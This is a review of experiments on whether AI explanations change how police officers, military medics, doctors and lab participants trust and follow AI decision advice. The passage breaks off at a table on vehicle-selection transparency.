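After a robbery, police try to block the roads the suspects are likely to take. The Dutch police were developing an AI system to predict those escape routes, and the researchers built a mock version for an online survey. In May 2021, contacts in four local departments sent the survey to about 400 officers with street-level experience. The analysis covers 124 of them, who worked through up to three cases: a burglary, the robbery of a cash machine and a stabbing. Some officers stopped early, which left 294 responses.

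Each case had a short description and a map with two locations where the officer could help fence off the area. The AI recommended one, and the officer chose where to go. The researchers had interviewed other officers to find out which location fitted professional judgement. They randomised whether the AI recommended that location or the other one, and whether it gave a reason.

In the cash-machine case, two robbers drove off west in a fast car. The officers interviewed said that such robbers almost always head for a highway, so they favoured the location by the highway entrance. When the AI gave a reason for recommending that location, it was that "suspects of robberies often flee via the highway". The other reasons, paraphrased here, were just as short.

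| Case | Reason for the location police favoured | Reason for the other location |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary: two suspects fled north on a scooter with a German plate | It is on the quickest route to Germany | Burglars often escape along quiet roads |
| Cash-machine robbery: two suspects drove west in a fast car | Robbers often take the highway | A block here keeps the suspects out of the next town |
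| Stabbing: one suspect drove east in a red car | It is a central point on a major road leading east | Many possible escape routes meet here |

Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7 on five statements, including whether the AI had used the correct information and whether its recommendation was correct. The four groups gave these average ratings.

| | No reason | One-sentence reason |
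|---|---|---|
| Advice conflicted with professional judgement | 4.73 (72 responses) | 4.98 (90 responses) |
| Advice agreed with professional judgement | 5.26 (56 responses) | 5.25 (76 responses) |

The statistical model allowed for the fact that most officers answered more than once. Trust was 0.38 points lower when the advice conflicted with professional judgement (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62, p = .003). Officers trusted advice slightly less when it came without a reason (beta = −.133, 95% confidence interval −.400 to .134, p = .328), but the interval includes zero, so it is unclear whether reasons made any difference.

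Officers noticed the reasons, since they rated the explained advice as more detailed. The reasons may still have raised trust modestly, because the interval extends to 0.40 points, slightly more than the estimated effect of agreement. The two intervals overlap too much to establish Selten and colleagues' claim that prior knowledge matters far more than explanation.

Officers who received agreeing advice without a reason also reported more trust in technology generally (5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.03 to 5.16 in the other groups), which adds to the doubt. That trust may have raised their rating of 5.26, which would exaggerate the effect of agreement and hide some of the effect of reasons. The researchers considered the difference too small to matter much and noted that the advice itself might have influenced the answers about trust in technology.

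The reasons also had little chance to persuade anyone when the advice agreed with professional judgement. An officer who expects robbers to take the highway learns nothing when the AI tells her that they often do. A reason for the other location could be new to her, and when the advice conflicted with professional judgement, the average rating rose from 4.73 to 4.98 with reasons. The effect of reasons did not differ significantly between agreeing and conflicting advice (p = .42), but with this sample the study could reliably have detected only a very large difference, of about 0.9 points.

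Most of the reasons were general rules about criminals or roads. None included new evidence from the incident, such as a camera sighting of the car on a back road. Such evidence would give the officer a cue she had missed, and the interviews with fire commanders suggest that people need this kind of help. The experiment therefore tested a weak form of explanation, though a realistic one for software that has learned general patterns from past crimes.

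### Automation bias or confirmation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to let a computer's output replace one's own search for information. Someone with this bias may follow a computer's advice despite clear signs that it is wrong, or miss a problem because the computer has not flagged it. Researchers have documented it mainly in aviation and health care. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and believe information that supports a conclusion one already favours.

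If an officer expects the robbers to take the highway but the AI sends her to the road into town, automation bias would lead her to go there without thinking further about the highway, while confirmation bias would lead her to dismiss the advice. Selten and colleagues concluded that their results fit confirmation bias, because officers put more trust in advice that agreed with their professional judgement.

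The results count against the idea that officers accept whatever a computer tells them. But even an unbiased officer should trust advice less when it contradicts her. Suppose she picks the better of two locations 70% of the time, the AI does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The AI is then right 90% of the time when they agree, but only 63% of the time when they disagree. She should therefore trust the AI much less when it disagrees with her, but still follow it.

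To demonstrate confirmation bias, researchers would have to show that officers gave conflicting advice less weight than its accuracy deserved. But the mock AI's advice had no accuracy to measure, because the AI had no track record, there were no real suspects to catch, and neither location was objectively right. The rating scale itself also creates part of the effect. Officers rated their agreement with a statement that the AI had given a correct recommendation, and an officer who preferred the other location could hardly agree strongly.

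Automation bias is also possible. Even when the advice went against professional judgement, the average rating was close to 5, above the scale's midpoint of 4. But the experiment can't measure over-reliance or accuracy of use, because there was no right answer to show when officers had followed wrong advice.

Selten and colleagues suggest that officers' independence lets them correct a faulty AI. That holds only if the officers are right where the AI is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that officers won't correct an AI that shares their prejudices, and that an AI freed of prejudice may not change a prejudiced officer's mind.

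### Did the reasons change where officers went?

Selten and colleagues don't report how often officers followed advice with and without reasons. They report only that officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it (beta .243, 95% interval .006 to .480, p = .045). In their model, an officer who rated their trust at 4 had a 52% chance of going where the AI suggested, and one who rated it at 6 had a 64% chance.

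This link may not be causal, because the researchers did not randomise trust. An officer who had favoured a location from the start would probably both trust the advice to go there and follow it. Even if the link is causal, a reason that raised trust by 0.13 points would raise the share of advice followed by less than one percentage point. A rise of 0.40 points, the most the interval allows, would add about two percentage points. Reasons could have had a larger effect on choices only if they also worked in some way that the trust ratings did not measure.

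The published statistics also imply that officers followed the advice in 170 of 294 responses, or 58%. Choosing at random between the two locations would have matched the advice about 50% of the time. The AI's advice conflicted with professional judgement in 162 responses and agreed with it in 132. So even if officers followed the advice every time it agreed, they must have followed at least 38 of the 162 conflicting recommendations, or 23%.

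Either the AI changed some officers' minds, or some officers preferred the "wrong" location all along. The second explanation is quite plausible, because officers rated how well the advice matched their own judgement on a seven-point scale, and the advice meant to agree with them scored only about one point higher than the advice meant to disagree.

Some officers saw the cases without any advice, and their choices would show how many would have gone to each location anyway. The researchers left this group out of the analysis because it didn't bear on their hypotheses. They could also have compared how often officers followed advice given with and without a reason, although with this many responses they would probably have detected only a gap of about 16 percentage points or more.

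The results might differ in either direction during a live incident. Officers found the cases fairly realistic, but they answered an online survey, without radio traffic or fleeing suspects. Selten and colleagues note that officers on duty often work in small teams and have to decide quickly. A colleague might challenge the AI's reason, or nobody might have time to read it.

Police rules also affect how much difference reasons can make. In case studies that Selten and colleagues cite, Dutch officers treated a predictive policing system as an aid, whereas German officers had less freedom to depart from its recommendations. If an officer has to follow the advice, a reason might help her understand her orders but can't do much to change her decision.

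Explanations have had a clearer effect on the public. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, researchers showed 717 people in the Netherlands a mock version of another police system. Every type of explanation tested raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The effect may be clearer because most citizens have no professional judgement to weigh against the advice. But this experiment also had nearly six times as many participants as the police one, so it could detect smaller effects.

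### Retired officers and fuller explanations

A one-sentence explanation may be too short to change an experienced officer's mind. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested much fuller explanations on 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public. They recruited retired officers partly because serving officers were reluctant to take part while the EU's new AI law was under discussion.

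Participants made eight decisions about where to send a police patrol. They had three minutes for each decision, which followed these steps.

1. They read investigation notes, which included their own supposed diary and a tip from the intelligence unit, and chose one of the possible crime hotspots.
2. The AI chose a hotspot. Depending on the group, it gave no explanation, a written one, a visual one, or both together.
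3. They made a final choice, knowing that a correct one would earn 10 points and a wrong one would cost 10. They learned their score only at the end.

The written and visual explanations both included a confidence score, the percentage that each main factor had contributed, a similar past case and the weather forecast. Participants who saw either version therefore also had more to read.

On a scale from −100 to +100, the retired officers who saw text and visuals together gave the AI an average trust rating of 61, compared with 41 for the others. The 12 officers were split into four groups of about three, so one officer's unusually high rating could have produced this large gap. The officers' decisions did not differ in any major way between the groups.

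Among the 180 members of the public, the type of explanation made no detectable difference to trust (p = .479). It also made no detectable difference to how often people switched to the AI's choice, how often their final choice matched it, or how well they followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. This is more direct evidence about reliance than the Dutch police experiment offers, although the participants had no police experience. Participants rated the visual and combined versions as more useful than no explanation, but the analysis treated each person's eight ratings as if they came from eight different people, which makes this result look more certain than it is.

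The finding about accuracy is harder to interpret because of how the researchers set the right answers. Nobody can know the best place for a patrol, so they decided in advance when the AI and the notes would be correct. The AI was right in two of the four rounds in which it had good data about the area, and in two of the four in which it had poor data. So even an explanation that perfectly conveyed the quality of the AI's data would not have helped anyone spot its mistakes.

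Each set of notes included a much better clue, which was how long the participant had supposedly worked in the area. When this was more than three years, the notes pointed to the right hotspot every time, and when it was less than a year, they did so only once in four rounds. Someone who trusted the notes in the first case and the AI in the second would have got six rounds right. The retired officers averaged about four, the same as if they had always accepted the AI's choice, and the public averaged about three. Participants mainly needed to know when to trust their own notes, which they could not learn from the AI's reasons.

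The participants' comments help explain why the explanations had so little effect. Half the retired officers wrote that they had followed their own reasoning before looking at the AI's recommendation. One, who had rated their trust in such systems at 2 out of 10 before starting, wrote that using AI for predictive policing was fundamentally wrong because nobody can train a system to do police work. That officer was in the group without explanations, so the objection was to the use of AI in policing itself. Mehrotra and colleagues also quote a comment that even explanations would not help people trust a fundamentally biased system.

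Twelve members of the public said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work. More detail may have encouraged them to rely too much on the AI.

### Military medics and triage with no agreed answer

In a mass-casualty incident, medics have more injured people than they can treat at once and must decide whom to treat first. Two experienced medics with the same facts may disagree about whether to treat a badly wounded attacker before a less badly wounded victim.

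The US military's research agency, DARPA, set up a programme called In the Moment to study AI for triage decisions. It planned to collect decisions from an AI matched to human priorities, an unmatched AI and a human professional (DARPA, 2022). Other triage professionals would then see the decisions without knowing who or what had made them, and say which decision-maker they would trust to take over. This role differs from a decision aid's because the medic hands over the decision instead of receiving advice about it.

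In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results from 64 US military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers first measured each person's priorities, such as how much weight they gave to a patient's responsibility for the situation or membership of the same unit. They then showed participants decisions from AI systems that matched those priorities to different degrees.

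Medics gave higher trust ratings to AI whose decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was weak (r = .22 to .23), so the match accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. They showed a stronger preference when they had to choose between the matched AI and the unmatched one, delegating to the matched AI 85% of the time.

A medic's preference for a stand-in with the same priorities resembles the Dutch finding that officers trust advice they agree with. It would be odd to call the medic's preference a bias, though, because it involves no factual mistake, whereas an officer who rejects a roadblock may be wrong about where the robbers went. Patients may still have good reason to object to some priorities, such as medics treating members of their own unit first.

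British researchers used the same methods with military medics in October 2025. The medics reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026) from Dstl, the UK government's defence laboratory. This lets researchers measure the medics' opinion of the decisions separately from their opinion of AI. The announcement gives no results, and neither it nor the American results describe a comparison between decisions made with and without explanations.

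*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison as part of the same programme, but with 263 members of the public who had no medical training. Participants made a series of triage choices and then saw what an artificial decision-maker had done in similar cases. One group could read its reasons by pressing a button, another saw them automatically, and a third got none. All three groups rated their trust in the decision-maker.

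People who had made the same choice as the AI had 1.87 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating (p = .02). Having no explanation seemed to lower trust, but the result was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.64, p = .10). It made almost no difference whether the reasons appeared automatically or behind a button. This finding could help in designing crowded emergency screens, but Smith and colleagues don't report how many people pressed the button.

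In the study by Smith and colleagues, going without an explanation reduced trust among people who disagreed with the decision (odds ratio 0.64). For people who agreed, the odds ratio works out at about 0.90, so going without an explanation hardly affected their trust. The difference between the two groups was not significant (p = .36), so the data can't show which group was affected more. Smith and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanations had the greatest effect when people already agreed with the decision.

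The Dutch police ratings show the same pattern. Giving a reason raised trust by 0.25 points when the advice conflicted with professional judgement and made no difference when it agreed. Chance could easily have produced both results, but the pattern deserves a proper test because a reason can change a decision only if the responder would otherwise have decided differently from the advice. The test would need cases with known right answers, since trusting conflicting advice more does harm when the advice is wrong.

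### Emergency managers, firefighters and a warning about over-reliance

The evidence on emergency managers is too limited to support a conclusion. Alper describes an experiment in which showing feature contributions raised the trust of 48 emergency managers and wildfire specialists by 27.4% and cut their decision time by 18.6%, but searches in English and Turkish found only an abstract and no description of the experiment's design.

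Research with firefighters has mostly tested other kinds of information, such as the crew data in the experiment by Koenczoel and colleagues. The College of Policing's *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts* (2026) describes a student's experiment with people who have worked in British law enforcement or intelligence. Some of them see an AI risk score for a terrorism suspect, with the model's stated accuracy and a suggested action. The study aims for about 24 people per group, enough to reliably detect only large effects, and its description does not mention comparing advice with and without reasons.

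In a student project at the Florida Institute of Technology, *Interoperability for Human-AI Teaming and Decision-Making in Extreme Contexts* (2026), King gave 87 people three emergency scenarios. They could accept the AI's decision, rely on human judgement or combine the two. King varied both the AI's reliability (high or low) and its rationale (clear or ambiguous), but doesn't say in the poster whether any of the participants were responders.

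When a highly reliable AI gave a rationale, about half the participants accepted its decision outright in all three scenarios, and people in this group were more likely to end up with the worse option. King interprets this as over-reliance, which would mean that giving a reason can make a responder's decision worse. Participants who saw a low-reliability AI without a rationale were the least likely to accept its decision.

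But these two groups differed both in how reliable the AI was and in whether it gave reasons, so comparing them can't show which difference led people to accept the advice. If the four groups were about equal in size, "about half" of one group is also only around 11 people. It would be more useful to compare people who saw an equally reliable AI with and without a rationale, but the poster's discussion doesn't give that comparison.

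## Do explanations change what emergency and intensive-care doctors do?

Researchers have tested AI explanations directly on doctors more often than on police officers or emergency managers. These tests bear on emergency work because the participants are trained staff deciding about acutely ill patients, often in situations that would leave them only minutes. But an intensive-care doctor has monitors, blood results and notes, and can usually ask a colleague when unsure, whereas a paramedic at a car crash may have little more than what she can see and hear. The experiments also used simulated patients or past cases, and most let doctors take their time.

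### Drug doses for patients with sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors give fluid through a drip and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose both doses for the next hour. The study's AI advice came from AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 patients in Boston.

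Each doctor reviewed 16 patient cases on a computer, the first four for practice. For the other twelve, the screen showed the patient's data either alone or with one of three additions, and every doctor saw all four kinds of display. The researchers then compared the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient.

| Shown with the patient's data | Average shift in fluid dose | Time per patient |
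|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (baseline) | 83 seconds |
| Doses other doctors had given to similar patients | 70 ml/h | 83 seconds |
| The AI's dose | 90 ml/h | 79 seconds |
| The AI's dose and an explanation | 85 ml/h | 83 seconds |

The AI's suggested dose changed what doctors prescribed, both without an explanation (p = .002) and with one (p = .007). Adding the explanation had no detectable further effect. The results for vasopressors were similar, with an average shift of 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without an explanation. Differences in time were well within what chance could produce.

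The result does not rule out a moderate effect. If the published spreads describe variation among the 24 patients in the experiment, the explanation could have raised or lowered the average shift by roughly 40 ml/h. The measure ignores the direction of a shift, so ordinary disagreement between doctors produces some shift even when the extra information is useless. That is probably why the 70 ml/h shift for colleagues' doses was not statistically significant (p = .87). Because no one knows the right dose, the experiment measured how far the advice shifted doctors' doses, not whether patients would have been better off.

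The explanation itself was weak. AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests a dose for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. A doctor could see from this why the software put her patient in that group, but not why people in the group should get that dose. A simple list of feature contributions would at least have shown which measurements pushed the dose up or down. Several doctors said the listed items did not seem physiologically plausible, which is unsurprising if they expected reasons for the dose.

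### Did doctors use explanations to catch dangerous advice?

The same research group then built a simulated ward round in which some of the advice was plainly dangerous. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports what the 38 doctors decided. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where only 19 of them looked, because the eye-tracking glasses did not work properly for the rest.

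Each doctor treated six simulated patients with sepsis. The patient was a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher acted as the nurse.

1. She examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor.
2. A large screen beside the bed showed the AI's doses and four explanations at once. These covered how much better the AI rated its doses than the alternatives, how they would change the patient's risk of death, which five measurements mattered most, and which three past cases had influenced the AI most.
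3. She confirmed or changed her own doses, and said whether she would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The researchers invented all the advice. They labelled it unsafe if it involved an extreme overdose or underdose, such as sharply raising the vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure and leaky, infected heart valves. Doctors who piloted the cases agreed with 93% of the labels. Each participant received safe advice for four patients and unsafe advice for two.

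Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If letting safe advice through counts as a hit, sensitivity (d′) is about 1.5 and bias (c) is about +0.2, so they told the two apart fairly well and leaned slightly towards rejection. Festor and colleagues also give a figure of 92% for unsafe advice, which also counts requests for a senior colleague's opinion. Some of those requests reflected ordinary caution, as doctors had asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, compared with 57% after unsafe advice.

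The explanations may have had little to do with this. Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. Nagendran and colleagues attribute nearly all of the increase to the recommendation itself. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference the study was too small to confirm or rule out. If those averages are for each of the four explanations, together they account for about 76 of the 258 extra fixations, and the recommendation's share is smaller than "nearly all" suggests.

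Doctors also didn't look at the chart or the monitor more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They had already chosen a dose, so they could notice an extreme recommendation by comparing it with their own. This comparison needs no explanation from the software, and it resembles how fire commanders use expectations.

The experiment could not show whether explanations help doctors reject bad advice. Every doctor saw all four explanations, so there was no comparison group without them. The explanations were also the same for safe and unsafe advice. In theory, a doctor catches bad advice by spotting a flaw in the reasons for it, but these explanations had no flaw that appeared only when the advice was unsafe. A doctor could still have noticed that the reasons didn't fit the dangerous dose.

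Spoken arguments rarely changed doctors' decisions either. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the "nurse" tried up to three times, following a script, to persuade the doctor to allow the AI's dose. Only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping a dangerous dose to allowing it.

Borderline advice would be harder to catch than these extreme doses. The doctors also had no time limit and took about five and a half minutes per patient.

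### Arrows on X-rays and the problem of advice that is always right

Explanations did seem to help in an online experiment with chest X-rays. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, recruited 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in emergency or internal medicine, who often have to read X-rays at night when no radiologist is available. Each doctor reviewed eight patients and received written findings and a diagnosis for each. Half the X-rays also had arrows marking the evidence. The researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

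The emergency and internal medicine doctors made the right diagnosis 5.7 percentage points more often with arrows (p = .042). Radiologists improved by 3.4 points, which could have been due to chance (p = .12). They were already right so often that they had little room to improve, although the arrows seemed to help them too on the hardest case.

But all the advice was correct. The researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if the doctor agreed with the advice, so a doctor who accepted all of it without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. The arrows therefore reduced under-reliance, but the experiment can't show how they would have affected over-reliance. An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues used the same X-rays without arrows and included wrong advice, which doctors often failed to reject.

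The evidence is also weaker for AI advice than the headline result suggests. In the statistical model, arrows multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.30 when the doctor thought the advice came from a radiologist. When the advice was labelled as an AI's, the multiplier was only about 1.31, calculated from the published figures. This difference could be due to chance (p = .14).

A radiologist had drawn the arrows, so they pointed to the actual signs of disease. Such an arrow shows a doctor a sign she may have missed, and she can check it by looking at that part of the image. Real software can only show which parts of the image affected its output, and those may not be where the disease is.

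In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of this more realistic kind with both good and bad advice. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs no longer work well enough. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Some of the AI's predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from deliberately biased models, one of which rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the areas of the X-ray that the model relied on.

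| | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians working without AI were right 73.0% of the time, and the table shows changes from that level. With the biased models, heatmaps reduced the drop in accuracy by 2.3 points, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment suggests that heatmaps can't be relied on as a safeguard, because clinicians who had them still did much worse with biased advice than with no AI. It doesn't prove that heatmaps are useless, since at the top of the confidence interval they would have prevented nearly two-thirds of the drop.

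The heatmaps gave clinicians a visible clue to the model's age bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted features such as low bone density, which reveal a patient's age but have no bearing on pneumonia. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Someone could misread a heatmap by taking a coloured patch as a sign of disease, when it shows only which parts of the image the model used.

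In other experiments with doctors reading scans, the benefit of explanations varied. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of diseased images spotted and healthy images cleared, was 79.1% with unexplained advice and 83.8% with explanations (p = .010). Both groups spotted 90.4% of diseased images, which implies that the share of healthy images cleared rose from about 68% to 77%, so the explanations seem to have prevented false alarms. By contrast, the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. When the software also highlighted the areas it had used, their accuracy was 88.5%, a further rise that was not statistically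 significant.

### Organised information or a recommendation in the trauma room

When an injured child arrives in an emergency department, the team leader listens to reports from the ambulance crew and the person examining the patient. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated this with a spoken report lasting about 90 seconds. They asked 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians from six US hospital systems whether each of 12 patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Participants had to answer no later than 30 seconds after the report ended.

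Participants had no AI support for three of the patients. For another three, a screen collected the findings as the speaker gave them, marking abnormal values and showing whether vital signs were changing. For the other six, the same screen also displayed a risk estimate and a recommendation at the end of the report. The researchers controlled the recommendations and made a quarter of them wrong. They had told participants that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

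Participants were more likely to be right with information and a recommendation than with no support (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone may or may not have helped (1.26, 0.79 to 1.98). Adding a recommendation to the information also made no clear difference (1.44, 0.96 to 2.14). Neither kind of support changed how long people took to decide.

Participants often decided while the speaker was still talking, and Mastrianni and colleagues give accuracy separately for answers settled before and after the report ended. This makes it harder to conclude that recommendations work and organised information doesn't.

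| Final answers that were right | No AI | Information | Information and recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled during the report | 56% | 55% | 64% |
| Settled after the report ended | 55% | 65% | 68% |

The first row can't reflect the recommendations, because they had not yet appeared. The groups in the last two columns had seen the same display up to that point, yet their results differ by nine points. Part of the gap arises because people who changed a wrong answer after seeing the recommendation are counted in the second row, but too few did so to explain most of it. Chance or an easier mix of patients probably explains much of the rest. The recommendations therefore seem to have contributed less than the overall result suggests.

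In a third of the decisions where a recommendation was due, the participant answered and moved on before it appeared. Those who did see one rarely changed their minds. They changed 15 (23%) of the 66 wrong answers they had given before seeing a correct recommendation, and two of the 31 right answers they had given before seeing a wrong one. These clinicians were harder to persuade in both directions than the people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, perhaps because of their training or the kind of confirmation bias that Selten and colleagues suspected in police officers.

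The experiment provides better evidence about the order in which information arrives than about explanations. Participants never saw a recommendation without the organised information, so nobody can tell whether the information made the recommendations more convincing. The result does suggest that a reason given with the final advice will often come too late, because the responder has already decided.

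Participants disagreed sharply about the AI's recommendations, which eighteen said they had considered and twelve said they had ignored. One emergency doctor found it useful that the AI made them stop and think, even when it was wrong. A surgeon disliked the second-guessing, objected that many of these decisions rest on values rather than data, and wanted to know whose recommendations had trained the system. A junior surgeon expected to fear contradicting the AI during a real emergency, and others worried about lawsuits if they overrode it.

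The surgeon's question about training concerns the whole system, so explaining one patient's result wouldn't answer it. Before designing the display, the researchers surveyed 19 doctors about what it should show. Most wanted the recommendation, the probability that the patient would need the treatment, and the patient data the model used. Only three wanted to know how the model was developed, and only three wanted to know how well it performed.

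Participants had fewer worries about the organised information, which one called "pretty objective". But choosing which findings to highlight can also mislead people. The display showed only findings that the team had already collected, so the team could easily overlook a missing test. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest also showing what is missing, to help a team leader decide whether to wait for it.

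### What doctors say about explanations and what they do

Researchers often judge explanations by asking people whether they found them useful. In the sepsis experiment, doctors' ratings of the explanations did not predict how closely they followed the advice being explained. The ratings were low, at 2.22 out of 5 among doctors in training and 1.97 among senior doctors. Doctors also said they were fairly unlikely to use an AI system for sepsis prescriptions, even though the AI's doses had just changed what they prescribed.

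In the simulation suite, doctors rated the explanations much more highly, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Again, their ratings of each type of explanation did not correlate with how much they looked at it. This evidence is weaker, because a study of 19 doctors would probably detect only a strong correlation. Looking at an explanation for longer also doesn't mean it is more useful, since doctors may need only a glance at a good chart.

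The trauma participants ranked the organised information as more effective than no support, although their accuracy did not clearly improve. In the X-ray experiment, by contrast, arrows made the emergency and internal medicine doctors more accurate but hardly changed their confidence in their diagnoses.

Of seven medical imaging studies covered in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, four found that explanations were associated with higher trust. In one reviewed study, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. Such answers are poor evidence that an explanation will change what a doctor does at the bedside. They may still be sincere, and doctors may value explanations for reasons that don't affect the immediate decision, such as being able to justify it to a colleague.

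### Why an explanation might seem to have no effect

Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons why the explanations in the sepsis experiment made no difference. Helpful and harmful effects may also have cancelled out, and each of these possibilities leads to a different prediction.

| Possible cause | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Ceiling: the bare advice had already persuaded doctors as much as it could | Doses already close to the AI's dose, and more effect from explanations where the bare advice persuades few people |
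| Implausible reasons | A larger effect from reasons that doctors find sensible, and little from nonsensical ones |
| A quick rule, such as always ignoring the explanation | An effect in the first few cases that then fades, or doctors who split into steady users and steady ignorers |
| Opposing effects | More acceptance of both right and wrong advice, with little change in overall accuracy |

To look for a ceiling, researchers can ask for a dose before and after the advice and calculate how far the doctor moved:

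influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (AI's dose − first dose)

If a doctor plans to give 100 ml/h, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150, the AI's influence is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. A value of 1 would mean that she adopted the AI's dose completely, so an explanation couldn't increase its influence. The sepsis experiment didn't collect first doses, but the simulated ward round did. Doctors there changed a dose in only 46% of cases, and after safe advice their final fluid dose was still an average of 171 ml/h away from the AI's. This is evidence against a ceiling effect in that group, because the doctors could have moved much closer to the AI's dose. A ceiling effect is more plausible for the radiologists in the X-ray experiment, who were right nearly 95% of the time when AI advice came with arrows.

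Researchers can test whether the content of the reasons matters by replacing good reasons with bad ones without telling the doctors. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used this method. Clinicians chose an insulin dose alone, then with the AI's dose, and then with reasons as well. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons so that each patient measurement appeared with the wrong contribution. If doctors respond equally to real and shuffled reasons, they are probably reacting to the presence of an explanation without weighing its content. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine in which people moved further towards advice that came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor.

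This test could also have improved the simulated ward round. If some unsafe doses had come with explanations that exposed the mistake and others with no explanation, the researchers could have measured whether explanations helped doctors catch unsafe doses.

The quick-rule account fits the timings in the sepsis experiment, where doctors spent only about four seconds longer on advice with an explanation than on advice without one. But a doctor could read five familiar measurements in four seconds, so the timings don't confirm the account. Nagendran and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could check whether the explanations had more effect in the early cases.

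In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on AI predictions more, but much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions. The explanations made people less discerning, but measuring accuracy alone would have missed this because overall accuracy did not change meaningfully. The sepsis experiment can't reveal such an effect because it had no right answers to compare with the doctors' doses.

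### The missing trial in emergency departments

No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given doctors in a working emergency department the same AI advice while randomising the explanation. It is less certain whether such a trial exists for ambulance crews. Recent experiments still test doctors on set cases away from patients. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 physicians to do a radiology task with no AI, standard AI output, a list of possible diagnoses, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. With 23 to 30 physicians in each group, an experiment like this can reliably detect only large differences between formats.

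*Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a paper on conversational AI for diagnosis, reports that little is understood about how the presentation of a system's explanations interacts with the system's reliability. A trial in an emergency department could study both if it recorded each doctor's first judgment, final decision and time taken, and used a later diagnosis to check which advice had been right. Asking for a first judgment would itself change how doctors work, because a doctor who has committed to an answer may be harder to persuade, as the trauma participants were.

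## Does showing more of the AI's reasoning help people tell good advice from bad?

In laboratory experiments by psychologists at the University of Western Australia, showing more of the AI's reasoning has mostly helped people accept right advice, and has done much less to help them reject wrong advice. Their task has known right answers, a fair amount of wrong advice, and a comparison between people who see more of the reasoning and people who see less. An experiment needs all three to answer this question, and most of the experiments with police officers and doctors lacked at least one.

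### Choosing a vehicle with an aid that is sometimes wrong

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft gave the task to 131 students in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024). On each trial, a student sends one of two uncrewed vehicles to search an area on a map. The student compares three values for each vehicle, which are how long it will take to arrive, how easily others could spot it, and how much fuel it will use. Lower is better for all three, and the screen gives each a weight, such as 80%, 10% and 10%. The map also shows four symbols for conditions such as rain, each of which changes one of a vehicle's values only if the symbol lies on that vehicle's path.

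The decision aid recommends one vehicle as Plan A and lists the other as Plan B. The student has 25 seconds to choose, then learns whether she and the aid were right. The advice is wrong on 25% of trials because the software leaves out a relevant condition, miscalculates the effect of one, or does both. The researchers told students the aid was only reasonably reliable.

Every student completed 100 trials with a low-transparency screen and 100 with a high-transparency screen. Both screens showed the map, the values, the weights and a written list of conditions, so students could always work out the answer themselves. The high-transparency screen showed more of the aid's own working.

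| | Low transparency | High transparency |
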